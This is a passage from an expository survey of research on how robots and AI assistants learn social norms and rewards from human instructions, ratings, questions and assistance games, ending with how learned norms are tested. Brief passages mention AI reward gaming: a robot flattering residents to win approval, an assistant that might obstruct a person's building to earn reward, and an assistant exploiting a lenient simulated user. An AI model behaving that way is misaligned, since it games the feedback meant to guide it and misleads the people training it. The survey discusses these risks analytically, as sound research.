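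These participants only watched, and they never found out whether their advice worked. Some of it, such as one person's wish that the robot be "programmed to learn from its mistakes", would not help a robot already in training. Hilpert and colleagues chose this design because people who teach a live robot adapt their feedback to whatever it responds to, which hides what they would have done by instinct. Knowing those instincts helps in designing an interface, but a working robot will receive the adapted feedback, and its software has to handle it.

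### One reward estimate for instructions and scores

A robot that accepts both instructions and scores needs some way of learning from them together. Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, built a learner that turns both into evidence about a single reward function. ("Demonstration" in the title means naming the correct action.) The learner moves around a grid of coloured cells, where one colour marks the goal and others mark prohibited rooms. It repeats four steps:

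1. It keeps an estimate of the reward for entering a cell of each colour, so it has five numbers to learn.
2. From these numbers it calculates Q(s, a), the long-term value of each move a in each cell s. It converts the Qs into a policy, π(a|s), which is the probability of making each move. Moves with a higher Q get a higher probability.
3. It makes a move, and the teacher either names the correct move or gives the actual move a score, f.
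4. It adjusts the five reward numbers so that the policy they produce fits the feedback better, and then recalculates the policy.

For instructions, the learner stores every one it has received and maximises the product of the probabilities that its policy gives to the named moves. For a score, it minimises

−f × log π(a|s)

A positive score makes the move more likely, and a negative score makes it less likely. Both kinds of feedback change the policy only through the reward numbers, so a lesson about one red cell applies to every red cell.

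The two formulas push the values of the robot's options in different directions. Suppose the lift robot asks with probability 0.5, refuses to yield with probability 0.3 and yields with probability 0.2, and, for simplicity, that it can adjust the value of each option separately. The table shows how strongly each kind of feedback pushes the three values.

| Feedback | Asking | Refusing | Yielding |
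|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction: "yield" | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| Score of −1 for refusing | +0.5 | −0.7 | +0.2 |

The bad score lowers the value of refusing, but asking gains the most, simply because the robot already favoured it. If yielding was the right act, the robot has moved further in the wrong direction. The instruction avoids this. It also doesn't have to mean that only one act is permissible. If a teacher says "yield" on half the occasions and "ask" on the other half, the best-fitting policy does each half the time.

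Hsiung and colleagues tested the learners with programs as teachers instead of people, on a grid of 5 by 10 cells. From each of the 50 starting cells, they checked how often the learner reached the goal and how often it entered a prohibited cell. One simulated teacher scored each move by its long-term consequences, given the learner's current behaviour. Learners that looked far ahead reached the goal but committed many violations, while short-sighted ones committed few violations but hardly ever reached the goal. A second teacher judged only the latest move, assumed perfect behaviour from then on and subtracted extra points for an immediate violation. Its learners committed few violations, and those that looked ahead also reached the goal.

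The team then mixed this better kind of score with instructions in seven proportions, from all instructions to all scores. Learners given more instructions tended to commit fewer violations, while those given more scores tended to reach the goal more often. A mix of 70% instructions and 30% scores appeared to be the best compromise, but the proportions made only a modest difference, so the result doesn't justify recommending 70/30 in general. The simulated teachers always knew the correct move and chose between instructing and scoring at random. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that real teachers might do better because they choose when to use each, though they might also do worse because they make mistakes.

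The fuller paper, *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), also let teachers say which rooms were acceptable instead of commenting on each step through them. The robot learned faster and performed better. This makes sense because a norm like "keep out of that room" applies to the whole room. A teacher who can comment only on single steps has to convey the rule one cell at a time, and the learner has to work out that the cells belong together.

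A weakness of putting norms into a reward function is that the robot can trade them against other rewards. If the goal is valuable enough and the detour long enough, the robot gets more reward by crossing a prohibited room. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little instead use an expert's demonstrations to work out which actions may be obligatory or permitted in a situation, and force the learner to take the obligatory ones. This also speeds up training because the learner has less to explore. But an expert may do the same thing every time out of habit or convenience, an objection that Scheutz and Arnold raised against learning norms from behaviour. A learner that mistakes a habit for an obligation will follow it even where it does harm.

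### A robot that asks first

A robot can ask about norms instead of waiting for a teacher to explain them. Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, drove a Pepper robot through ten places on a university campus: bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. In each place, Pepper filmed its surroundings and guessed what kind of place it was, and the experimenter typed in the right answer. Pepper then asked up to three yes/no questions about whether it was allowed to do a particular action there. It picked the actions at random from six: talking loudly, talking quietly, keeping quiet, listening, watching through its camera and walking around.

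Pepper learned that it could talk loudly only in kitchens and could not use its camera in bathrooms. It also learned that both talking quietly and staying silent were allowed in bathrooms. An action-signaling learner would have taken praise for one as evidence against the other, but a "yes" to a question about whether one act is permitted is not evidence about the others.

Pepper's method of storing the answers is less convincing. It used Sarathy and colleagues' intervals, in which a wide interval means little evidence. But a single "yes" produced the interval [1, 1], which means complete certainty. One answer from one person should have left the interval wide.

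The published results suggest that this certainty was misplaced. Pepper asked three questions in each of ten places and so received 30 answers. The table of permissions has 24 entries, six of which are mixed, such as [0, 0.5] for talking quietly in a classroom. If each mixed entry combines two conflicting answers, the table accounts for all 30, and every question that Pepper repeated got a different answer the second time. Perhaps the two classrooms differed, or perhaps the experimenter varied the answers on purpose. Either way, one answer was not enough to settle what Pepper may do in classrooms in general.

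Random questions also wasted some of the allowance, so Pepper never found out, for example, whether it may walk around in a library. It recognised only four of five new kinds of place as new, and identified only four of five familiar ones correctly. Without an experimenter to correct it, Pepper might mistake a library for a kitchen and talk loudly, even though it had learned the norms for both.

Many norms depend on things other than place. Ayub and Wagner mention work by Tan and colleagues, who used Baxter, a two-armed robot, to study norms of ownership. Whether a robot may throw away a cup depends on whose cup it is, so the robot has to learn who owns what as well as the rule. The answer to "May I throw this away?" is harder to learn from than the answer to "May I talk here?", because a "no" could be about the owner, the cup or throwing things away in general.

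### Learning from what people say

People rarely teach each other with only yes and no. In *Learning Rewards From Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2021) first collected the free-form remarks people made while teaching another person a cooperative task. They then built three artificial learners and repeated the experiment with these in place of the human learner.

Their method splits a remark into a sentiment (how pleased the speaker sounds) and the features that the sentiment is about. It then finds a weight for each feature that reproduces the sentiments. This could solve the lift robot's problem with apologies, where comparisons alone could not show whether people liked the yielding or the "sorry". Suppose a resident says "good job" after the robot yields and apologises, and the software scores the sentiment at 0.8. Another day she says "I'm glad you waited", which refers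 only to the yielding and also scores 0.8. Then

weight for yielding + weight for "sorry" = 0.8

weight for yielding = 0.8

so the weight for "sorry" is zero. Nobody had to suspect the apology or arrange a comparison without it.

Of the three learners, the literal one took the teachers' words at face value, the pragmatic one also made inferences from how people normally talk, and the third, a neural network, learned to predict rewards directly from the remarks. All three learned from their human teachers. The pragmatic learner performed nearly as well as human pupils, the literal one did less well, and the network came close to the literal one. Evidently, people convey a good part of what they teach by implication. Language software has improved a great deal since 2021, so the network's third place is a poor guide to what a trained system could do now.

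A sentiment still has the main limitation of a rating, because it doesn't show whether a pleased resident is expressing a taste or a norm. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) uses the wording of a sentence to make further distinctions. Its system turns the sentence into a record with four slots: behaviour, context, evaluation (how permissible the behaviour is) and prevalence (how common it is). "You should not eat on the bus" fills the evaluation slot, while "people never eat on the bus" fills the prevalence slot. The system can therefore record that cheating is both common and impermissible.

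The evaluation can be obligatory, optional or impermissible, and the system can also record that it is one of two without deciding which. To combine several people's testimony, it uses Dempster's rule, which multiplies the weights of statements and assigns each product to whatever the statements have in common. Suppose one resident says "you may wait for people", which means that waiting is obligatory or optional. Another says "you don't have to wait", which means that it is optional or impermissible. If the robot gives each statement a weight of 0.8 and leaves 0.2 undecided, the result is:

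| Conclusion about waiting | Weight |
|---|---|
| Optional | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 |
| Obligatory or optional | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| Optional or impermissible | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 |
| Undecided | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |

Neither resident said that waiting was optional, but the robot can infer that it probably is. Learners trained on approval have great difficulty reaching this "either is fine" conclusion.

The rule treats each statement as independent evidence. If two residents say "you may wait", the weight on that claim rises from 0.8 to 0.96, even if the second was only repeating the first. The system also depends on hand-written rules that look for phrases such as "you should". People often state norms less directly, as in "must be nice to have the lift to yourself", which contains neither "should" nor "not".

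### Combining many kinds of feedback

Methods that accept only one kind of feedback, or that treat variation in people's feedback as noise, may lose useful information, according to Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024) in *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*. In a simulation reported in *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019), a robot learned to sort objects 80% faster with both instructions and evaluative feedback on its actions than with evaluative feedback alone, even though it did not know at first what the instructions meant. The teacher was a program that was always available and never wrong, so the gain with human teachers would probably be smaller.

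In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on six kinds of simulated feedback in ten test environments. They found that varied feedback can produce strong reward models, but warn that each kind may introduce its own bias.

Developers who combine several kinds of feedback usually decide by hand how much each should count. *MAVRL* (2026) uses Bayes' rule instead. It assumes that demonstrations, comparisons, ratings, rankings and presses of a stop button all come from one hidden reward function. Each kind has its own formula for how likely that feedback would be under a given reward function, and the method multiplies these likelihoods to combine the evidence. Across a range of test environments, learning from the kinds together worked better than learning from any one of them, and the resulting behaviour held up better when the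 environment changed.

These good results depend on judging correctly how reliable each kind of feedback is. Suppose a teacher makes mistakes 10% of the time whatever method she uses, but the learner assumes that her instructions are wrong only 1% of the time. One instruction would shift the learner's odds between two norms by a factor of 99, while a correctly modelled rating would shift them by a factor of 9. One mistaken instruction would therefore outweigh two correct ratings, which together shift the odds by a factor of 81. This learner could do worse with both instructions and ratings than with ratings alone. In Hsiung and colleagues' grid, too, one kind of score made the learner sacrifice either the goal or the norms, even though the simulated teacher knew exactly what was right.

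### What the extra signals cost

Writing a reason takes longer than pressing a button, and answering questions interrupts people. Ayub and Wagner limited Pepper to three questions per place because they expected people to get annoyed, though they admit the number was arbitrary. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that repeated requests for approval burden users, and that asking is pointless if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to answer. This is another reason to save questions for cases where the remaining norms conflict.

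More awkwardly, the reasons people give for a judgment may not be their actual reasons. In Wu's experiment, many raters fluently justified answers they had rejected. A resident who says "yield, because she's in a wheelchair" might have objected to the robot's tone. If the learner accepts the stated reason, it will attribute the objection entirely to the wheelchair and keep speaking rudely to everyone else.

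For norms, though, the stated reason is sometimes better evidence than the rating, because norms are what people demand of each other and a public reason shows what they are prepared to demand. Someone who approves of a robot because it flattered her is unlikely to propose flattery as a rule for the building. When a reason and a rating conflict, the learner can change the feature named in the reason and ask again. For example, if the stated reason for yielding to a woman was her wheelchair, the learner can ask whether the robot should also have yielded if she had been on foot. A "yes" would mean that the wheelchair was not the whole reason. This requires another question, so it is worth doing mainly for norms that matter.

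Explanations also work only if the teacher and the learner have enough in common. Language relies on shared conventions, as Sumers (2022) notes. Perception matters too, since a robot whose camera can't tell a wheelchair from an office chair gains little from a reason that mentions wheelchairs. *Show or Tell?* (2020), an earlier experiment, had one person teach another to collect valuable objects in a game and varied how much of the scene they both perceived. Demonstration held up better than explanation when their perceptions differed. So a teacher who isn't sure what the robot can see may do better to demonstrate than to explain.

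Sometimes the learner cannot represent the lesson at all. Hsiung and colleagues' learner can represent only the colours of cells. If the rule is "keep out of the red rooms during visiting hours", a teacher will send it into red cells in the morning and forbid them in the afternoon. The best fit is a reward for red somewhere in between, which is wrong at both times of day, and further lessons will only make that estimate more precise. Mirsky and colleagues list as an open problem getting a learner to recognise when it cannot represent what a person is trying to teach.

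The best warning sign is contradictory feedback that persists as the robot gets more lessons. *MAVRL*'s uncertainty estimates help locate scarce or conflicting feedback. But conflict can also come from careless teachers or from teachers who disagree. To find the cause, someone has to show a teacher two of the conflicting cases and ask what the difference was. If the teacher answers "visiting hours", the robot needs a clock before it gets more lessons.

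## Teaching as a cooperative game

The methods so far give the robot formulas for interpreting what people do, but they don't model how people adapt their teaching to the robot. For example, a resident who answers "visiting hours" when the robot asks about two conflicting lessons has considered what information the robot lacks and chosen her words accordingly. An assistance game models both teacher and learner, treating them as players who share a goal that only the teacher knows.

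### One goal that only the human knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the game for one human and one robot. It consists of:

- a set of situations, and a set of actions for each player
- the probability of each next situation, given the present one and both players' actions
- a set of possible values for a parameter θ, which represents what the human wants
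- a reward function R, which depends on the situation, both actions and θ
- starting probabilities for the situation and θ, and a discount γ for later rewards

The human knows θ, while the robot has only starting probabilities for it, which it updates as it watches the human act. Both players receive the same reward. At the lift, θ could be norm A, B or C, and R would give the value of yielding under whichever holds.

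A robot can share a human's reward without copying the human's desires. If it sees someone reach for coffee every morning, it should help that person get coffee, not want coffee itself.

In this game, a rating is one of the human's moves. It gives the robot evidence about θ but no reward, so the robot gains nothing by flattering a resident into pressing the approval button. In theory, this removes the incentive for sycophancy. But a robot that mistakes a flattered resident's approval for considered approval will still draw the wrong conclusion about θ.

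Because the human and the robot share a reward, both also do better if the robot knows θ. This makes teaching and asking worthwhile without anyone programming them in.

### When to ask and when to wait

Suppose the lift robot must either yield or take the lift, and doesn't know which the person wants. Asking costs 1, in time and annoyance, and a wrong guess costs 10. If the robot's best guess has a probability p of being wrong, acting on it costs 10p on average. Asking costs 1 whatever p is, provided that the answer is correct. Asking therefore pays when

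10 × p > 1, or p > 10%

A robot that is 70% sure it should yield would lose 3 on average by guessing, so it should ask. If it is 95% sure, it would lose only 0.5 on average, so it should yield without asking.

Waiting can be better than either. Suppose a short pause carries a penalty of 0.3 and asking carries a penalty of 1. Eight times out of ten, the person settles the matter during the pause by stepping in or waving the robot ahead, and the other two times the robot has to ask. The average penalty is 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5, half the penalty for asking straight away.

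The 10% threshold depends on what happens afterwards. If one answer will serve for the next 20 trips, and nobody would correct the robot in the meantime, even a 2% chance of error means an expected loss of 20 × 10 × 0.02 = 4, so the question is worth asking. But if people can easily call the robot back, the loss from a wrong guess might be only 2. Asking would then be worthwhile only if the robot's best guess were more than 50% likely to be wrong, which is impossible with two options.

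### Demonstrating for a learner

A person can do a job well without showing a robot how to do it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot who make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

A person for whom θ is 0.49 values two staples at 1.02 and one of each at 1.00, so if she were working alone, she would make two staples. But the robot would then conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50, so she gives up 0.02 on her own turn to gain 4.1 on the robot's.

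More generally, two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92 × (1 − θ), while one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51 whatever θ is. These are equal when θ is 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, the upper cutoff is about 0.55, so she should make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Someone working alone would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

The team also ran simulations in which a robot watched a program demonstrate a path across a map with patches of high reward. A program that only maximized reward went straight to the best patch and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond that patch's location. A program designed to be instructive also visited the other good patch. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot performed better after watching the instructive paths.

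The robot learned best when it modeled its demonstrator as slightly imperfect. A robot that models the demonstrator as perfect predicts the same path for many different reward functions, so the human cannot show which of them is right.

Someone teaching the lift robot should act out cases that her own journeys wouldn't produce. For example, she might borrow a wheelchair and meet the robot when its mail is urgent, because two norms that fit her ordinary trips equally well would require different actions in that case.

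### Solving for both players together

In the paperclip example, the robot assumed that the person was working alone, and she took advantage of that assumption. A robot that treats the person as a teacher can infer more from the same act. Ho and colleagues found that people use rewards as messages, which suggests that robots often do have a teacher.

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, built both halves of this into one calculation. The human is pedagogic, meaning that she chooses acts partly for what they will tell the robot. The robot is pragmatic, meaning that it interprets her acts as chosen in that way. Two formulas describe them:

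P(human's act, given the goal) ∝ exp(β × Q)

robot's new belief in a goal ∝ old belief × P(human's act, given that goal)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and β is the reliability coefficient from earlier. Q is the total reward the pair can expect after the act, so it depends on what the robot will then believe. That belief depends on the first formula, which contains Q. Because each formula depends on the other, the algorithm searches for values that satisfy both, working backwards from the end of the task.

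The test was a simulated kitchen called ChefWorld, where the human has a recipe in mind but can't tell the robot what it is. Either of them can chop or slice, but only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread. In one episode, the human wants soup and the robot initially expects salad. On her second turn, she waits. Someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so a pragmatic robot concludes that she wants soup. A literal robot, which assumes that she acts as if it already knew the recipe, fails to infer this from the same moves.

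With four possible recipes, the pairs cooked the right one this often:

| How reliably the human picks good moves | Literal robot, human not teaching | Pragmatic robot, human teaching |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always picks the best | 71% | 100% |

Both players change between the columns, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from the human's teaching and how much from the robot's interpretation. The human was a program that behaved exactly as the robot's model of her predicted, which is the most favourable case.

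Fisac and colleagues point out that a game can have several solutions. If a person has a red button and a blue one, the robot could take the blue button to mean "fetch the blue object" or "fetch the red one". Either convention works if both players follow it. People usually settle on the obvious one, but mathematically it is no better than the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left this problem open too, noting that designers can't program the human to follow an agreed strategy.

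### Scouts that explain their plans

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022, *Science Robotics*) tried a game of this kind with real people. A player commands three robot scouts that must cross an unknown map of 20 by 20 tiles. The scouts have four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring, and collecting resources. The player receives weights for these goals, which add up to 100%, and the scouts must work out the weights. In each round, every scout proposes a plan, and the player accepts or rejects it.

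The scouts start with 25% on each goal and learn from the player's answers in two steps. The first step compares the team's prospects with and without the proposal, using a formula with the same form as Bradley–Terry. For example, if a plan would gain 2 points on time and lose 1 on exploring (invented numbers), a rejection suggests that exploring matters more than twice as much as time.

In the second step, the scouts assume that the player is teaching. Three yes-or-no answers have eight possible combinations. The scouts calculate how each combination would have changed their estimate, and assume that the player chose the one that brought the estimate closest to the true weights. They then move their estimate further in the direction that distinguishes the chosen combination from the others.

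The researchers varied how much the scouts explained. One group of players saw only the proposed routes. A second also saw a brief reason, for example that a route was among the best for saving time. A third saw what the scout expected to gain and give up, and how its estimate of the weights was changing. The researchers analyzed data from 135 university students, 45 in each group, after excluding 19 people who failed attention checks and 13 statistical outliers.

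Yuan and colleagues measured accuracy with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. If there are no ties, the share of goal pairs in the right order is (1 + τ) / 2.

| What players saw | τ between the scouts' weights and the true ones | Pairs of goals in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 0.2 | 60% |
| Brief explanations | 0.4 | 70% |
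| Full explanations | 0.5 | 75% |

The scouts learned little from players who saw only proposals, since guessing would put half the pairs in the correct order. They learned considerably more when players saw explanations, and the difference had appeared by a quarter of the way through the game. The difference in learning between brief and full explanations was not statistically significant, although full ones lengthened the average game from 22.5 to 32.3 minutes. Full explanations also gave players a more accurate idea of what the scouts had learned. Players' trust in the scouts didn't differ between the groups.

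When a person can only accept or reject a proposal, the learner has to guess what the person objected to, and the person has to guess why the learner made the proposal. If the lift robot proposes to go first "because my mail is urgent", a rejection is direct evidence about whether urgency is a good enough reason. The robot can also choose what to propose, and the most informative proposal is often one it is very unsure about. Yuan and colleagues worried that such proposals would make their scouts look unreliable, so they had the scouts propose the plan they currently rated best.

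The experiment gives much stronger evidence for explanations than for the teaching assumption. All three groups played with the same inference method, so the results don't show whether the second step improved on the first.

Some systems learn values during a task without modelling the person as a player in a cooperative game. *Human-Guided Moral Decision Making in Text-Based Games* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduces HuMAL, an algorithm that learns a person's values from a small amount of feedback while playing text adventures. HuMAL was tested with both simulated and human feedback on Jiminy Cricket, a benchmark of text games with detailed moral annotations. It improved task performance and reduced immoral behaviour in a variety of games, and it could adapt to different people's values. That flexibility suits preferences better than norms, because one person's liking for an action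 doesn't make the action acceptable.

### When nobody is teaching

A pragmatic robot, which assumes that the person it watches is teaching it, can badly misread someone who isn't. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that knows it may use the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. It watches someone take the pavement. If grass is allowed, a person who is just walking somewhere is equally likely to take either route, while a teacher would take the grass to show that it is allowed. A pragmatic robot would therefore conclude that grass is forbidden, even if the person wasn't teaching it anything.

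Suppose the robot starts out 50% confident that grass is forbidden, then sees a person walk on the pavement. A literal robot reasons that the person would take the pavement with probability 1 if grass is forbidden and 0.5 if it is allowed, so its confidence rises to 67%. A pragmatic robot becomes certain, because it assumes the person is teaching and a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. If grass is allowed and the person is only walking to work, she will still take the pavement half the time, and the pragmatic robot will then be certain that grass is forbidden.

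Milli and Dragan prove that this mistake is never better than the opposite one of taking a teacher literally. For any game in which both players receive the same payoff, the four pairings rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. pragmatic robot, teaching human
2. literal robot, teaching human
3. literal robot, human who isn't teaching
4. pragmatic robot, human who isn't teaching

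The proof has three steps, one for each neighbouring pair in the ranking. The pragmatic robot is by definition the best partner for a teaching human, so the first pairing is at least as good as the second. By assumption, teaching never makes the human worse off with a literal robot, so the second is at least as good as the third. The literal robot is by definition the best partner for a human who isn't teaching, so the third is at least as good as the fourth.

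They then used data from an experiment in which 60 people walked through a grid of coloured tiles, some safe and some costly. In the ordinary condition, participants earned bonuses only for their own points. In the other, they knew that a learner would watch them and that the learner's points would add to their bonus. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But the literal robot also did slightly better with the people who were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

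One reason is that people vary. Only 70% of the people trying to teach fit the model of a teacher better than the model of someone acting alone. In simulations with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy dropped by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This doesn't fully explain the result, since at 90% the pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one. People evidently departed from the model in other, unidentified ways.

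Giving the robot a more accurate model of people didn't help either. Milli and Dragan show with a small numerical example that a model can predict behaviour better and still lead to worse inferences. In a version of their example set at the lift, three people want to go first, and two of them step forward while one stands still. Another six are happy to let the robot go first, and two of them stand still while four step back. An accurate model gives standing still a probability of one third in both groups, so a robot that starts with equal beliefs stays at 50% when someone stands still. An inaccurate model that raises this probability to two thirds for the willing group makes the robot 67% confident that the person is willing, which is correct because two of the three people who stand still are willing.

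The inaccurate model does better only because its error offsets another one. The robot started by assuming that people were equally likely to be willing or unwilling, although twice as many were willing as unwilling. With the right starting beliefs, the accurate model would also have given 67%. A designer who improves only the model of behaviour may therefore make the robot's estimate worse.

### The case for reading more into people's acts

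Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) that a literal robot can leave people unable to get what they want. (Fernández Fisac also led the ChefWorld work.) In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. They can make a wide shape by putting both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape by putting one at the side and one on top.

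Someone who wants the wide shape has to put her block at the side. Someone who wants the tall one can start with either block. If the robot's belief in the wide shape is b, then after seeing a block at the side, the literal robot's belief rises to

2b / (1 + b)

With b at 0.2, this comes to 0.33. The robot still expects the tall shape, so it puts its block on top and builds the wrong thing. Putting her own block on top wouldn't help, because that also leads to the tall shape. Whenever b is below one third, she has no move that gets her the wide shape, and assuming that people are more rational doesn't change that.

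If the human puts her block at the side, a pragmatic robot takes this as a clear sign that she wants the wide shape, because if she wanted the tall one, she would have put the block on top to avoid misleading the robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a single round of this reasoning is enough for the best possible play if every goal has moves of its own and the human loses nothing by choosing them. They call the resulting robot corrigible, meaning that the human can always steer it to her goal. Their algorithm takes about as much computation as planning with a known goal, while solving assistance games in general is intractable.

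The objection still applies to this example. If 20% of people want the wide shape and the robot knows this, the model gives these success rates for people who make no mistakes:

| | Person just builds | Person builds to inform |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic robot | 60% | 100% |

The 60% arises because half the people who want the tall shape and aren't teaching start at the side, and the pragmatic robot misreads them. The pragmatic robot does better overall than the literal one only if more than half of all people build to inform. But the literal robot fails only people who want the less common shape, and they can't prevent it. Users of a pragmatic robot can learn its convention, though the paper doesn't include an experiment with people to test whether they would.

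### From four recipes to 10^400 houses

These games have only a few possible values, which the designers choose in advance. ChefWorld had at most four recipes. Yuan and colleagues gave each player one of seven sets of weights, so no player had to work out what they valued. As with norms A, B and C, the robot can't learn a goal that isn't on its list.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) greatly extended the list of possible goals, to more than 10^400. Its assistant helps a person build a house in an environment based on the game Minecraft. Only the person sees the blueprint. Both players gain 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose 1 for each mistake.

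A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, learned to do almost nothing, because most blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but the researchers warn that such an assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

AssistanceZero separates the problem into prediction and planning. A neural network predicts which house the person wants and what they will do next, based on what has happened so far. A search algorithm then simulates sequences of moves and picks a good one. This suits tasks where the assistant can do some parts early, such as digging the foundation, but must leave others, such as the decoration, until it knows more.

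The training also needs a simulated human. Programs that played for maximum reward finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. A program that imitated recordings of five people predicted their individual moves well but finished only 9%. A program that combined imitation with planning finished 26%, close to the human figure, and the team used it to train the final assistant.

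With this simulated human, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, which is the first stage of RLHF, built 3%. Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero handled corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

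Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare their assistant with one trained by full RLHF, which they considered hard to apply to single moves such as a step to the left. The number of possible goals is enormous, but every goal is a house, and the reward always counts correct blocks. The assistant couldn't learn a rule against building on a neighbour's plot, because no blueprint contains such a rule.

### Asking in ordinary language

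Laidlaw and colleagues only sketched how to use assistance games for language models. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) apply them without any training in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their system, REVOIR, has a language model list what the user might mean and weight each possibility. It then simulates the answers to a possible question, estimates how well it could act after each answer, and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks only if the result exceeds the value of acting now. This is the same calculation as in the lift robot example, with more possibilities.

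Under the rule, the assistant doesn't ask questions whose answers wouldn't change what it does. A lift robot may be very unsure which floor someone is going to, but if it would yield whatever the answer, it has no reason to ask.

On ADAPT, a benchmark in which an assistant plans household tasks to suit a user, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences. A model trained specifically to clarify requests satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat an assistant that always asked, by around six percentage points. When users could easily correct a finished answer, REVOIR often found no benefit in asking first. Ordinary reasoning models didn't make this adjustment, and asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned.

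Language models played the users in these tests, and simulated users can be too helpful. During training for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), an assistant learned to keep asking whether the user wanted to add anything. The simulated user answered each vague question by revealing the next part of its hidden goal, so the researchers had to write a stricter user for training.

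*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) checks for this problem. Its simulated user is instructed to answer only what the assistant asks, and a second model audited 667 of the user's answers to each of two trained assistants. Of the hidden details the user revealed, it volunteered only 1% to one assistant and 3% to the other. But the assistants had asked for most of the rest by topic rather than by naming the exact detail, and 31% and 20% of the answers revealed at least two details. The assistants therefore got their information largely by asking, though the simulated user answered broad questions more readily than many people would.

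An assistant can handle an unclear goal without asking about it. The assistant in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) can also give several answers to cover different meanings. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant that completes the obvious part of a program and leaves the decisions to the programmer. In a study with 18 people, participants accepted only 8.08% of its suggestions, but that was more than the 6.18% they accepted from a standard assistant. They also deleted less of what they had accepted from the assistant that left decisions to them.

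### A human who doesn't know the norm

All these games assume that the human knows θ. That is reasonable when θ is a recipe or a blueprint, but a resident may be mistaken about her building's norm, or the building may not have one yet. If she sincerely teaches the robot that urgent mail comes first, the teaching is a complete success by the game's measure once the robot agrees with her, whatever the other residents think.

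A designer could let θ stand for the community's norm and treat the resident's answers as fallible evidence of it. If she is wrong about the norm 30% of the time, asking and following her answer has an expected loss of 1 + 10 × 0.3 = 4. Asking would then be better than guessing only if the robot's own guess had more than a 40% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% if her answers were always right.

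When there are several residents, they may again disagree, and they also have a reason to mislead the robot. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people with different interests. People first show their preferences by choosing among options, and the robot then tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. As with ratings, people can gain influence by exaggerating, and results from voting theory suggest that no method of combining their choices fully removes this incentive.

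Pretending is inconvenient, though, when the choices are real. A resident who wants the robot to think she can't manage the stairs would have to keep waiting for the lift even when the stairs are quicker. Fickinger and colleagues explore how far this inconvenience discourages people from misleading the robot. Ratings lack this deterrent because a false click takes no more effort than an honest one.

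## Testing which norm was learned

The usual way to check what a robot has learned is to train the reward model on some of the ratings and measure how often it predicts the held-out ones. But the held-out ratings come from the same raters, form and situations as the training ratings, so they have the same gaps.

Suppose that the right norm and the wrong norm require the same act in the situations behind 95 of 100 held-out ratings, and different acts in the other five. If raters make mistakes 10% of the time, a reward model that learned the right norm agrees with 90% of the ratings. One that learned the wrong norm agrees with 90% of the 95 and 10% of the five, or 86% overall. With only 100 ratings, chance typically moves either figure by about three points, so a developer could easily miss the difference. If the building had no urgent mail while people were rating, the two figures may not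 differ at all. In Wu's experiments, corrupting many of the labels barely lowered pairwise accuracy, which is another reason to doubt that agreement with held-out ratings shows which norm was learned.

### What benchmark scores predict

Developers can also use a reward-model benchmark, a public collection of requests with answers of known quality. A reward model's score is usually the share of requests for which it ranks the right answer first. This test doesn't rely on the developer's own raters, but the developer still needs to know whether training with a high-scoring reward model leads to good behaviour.

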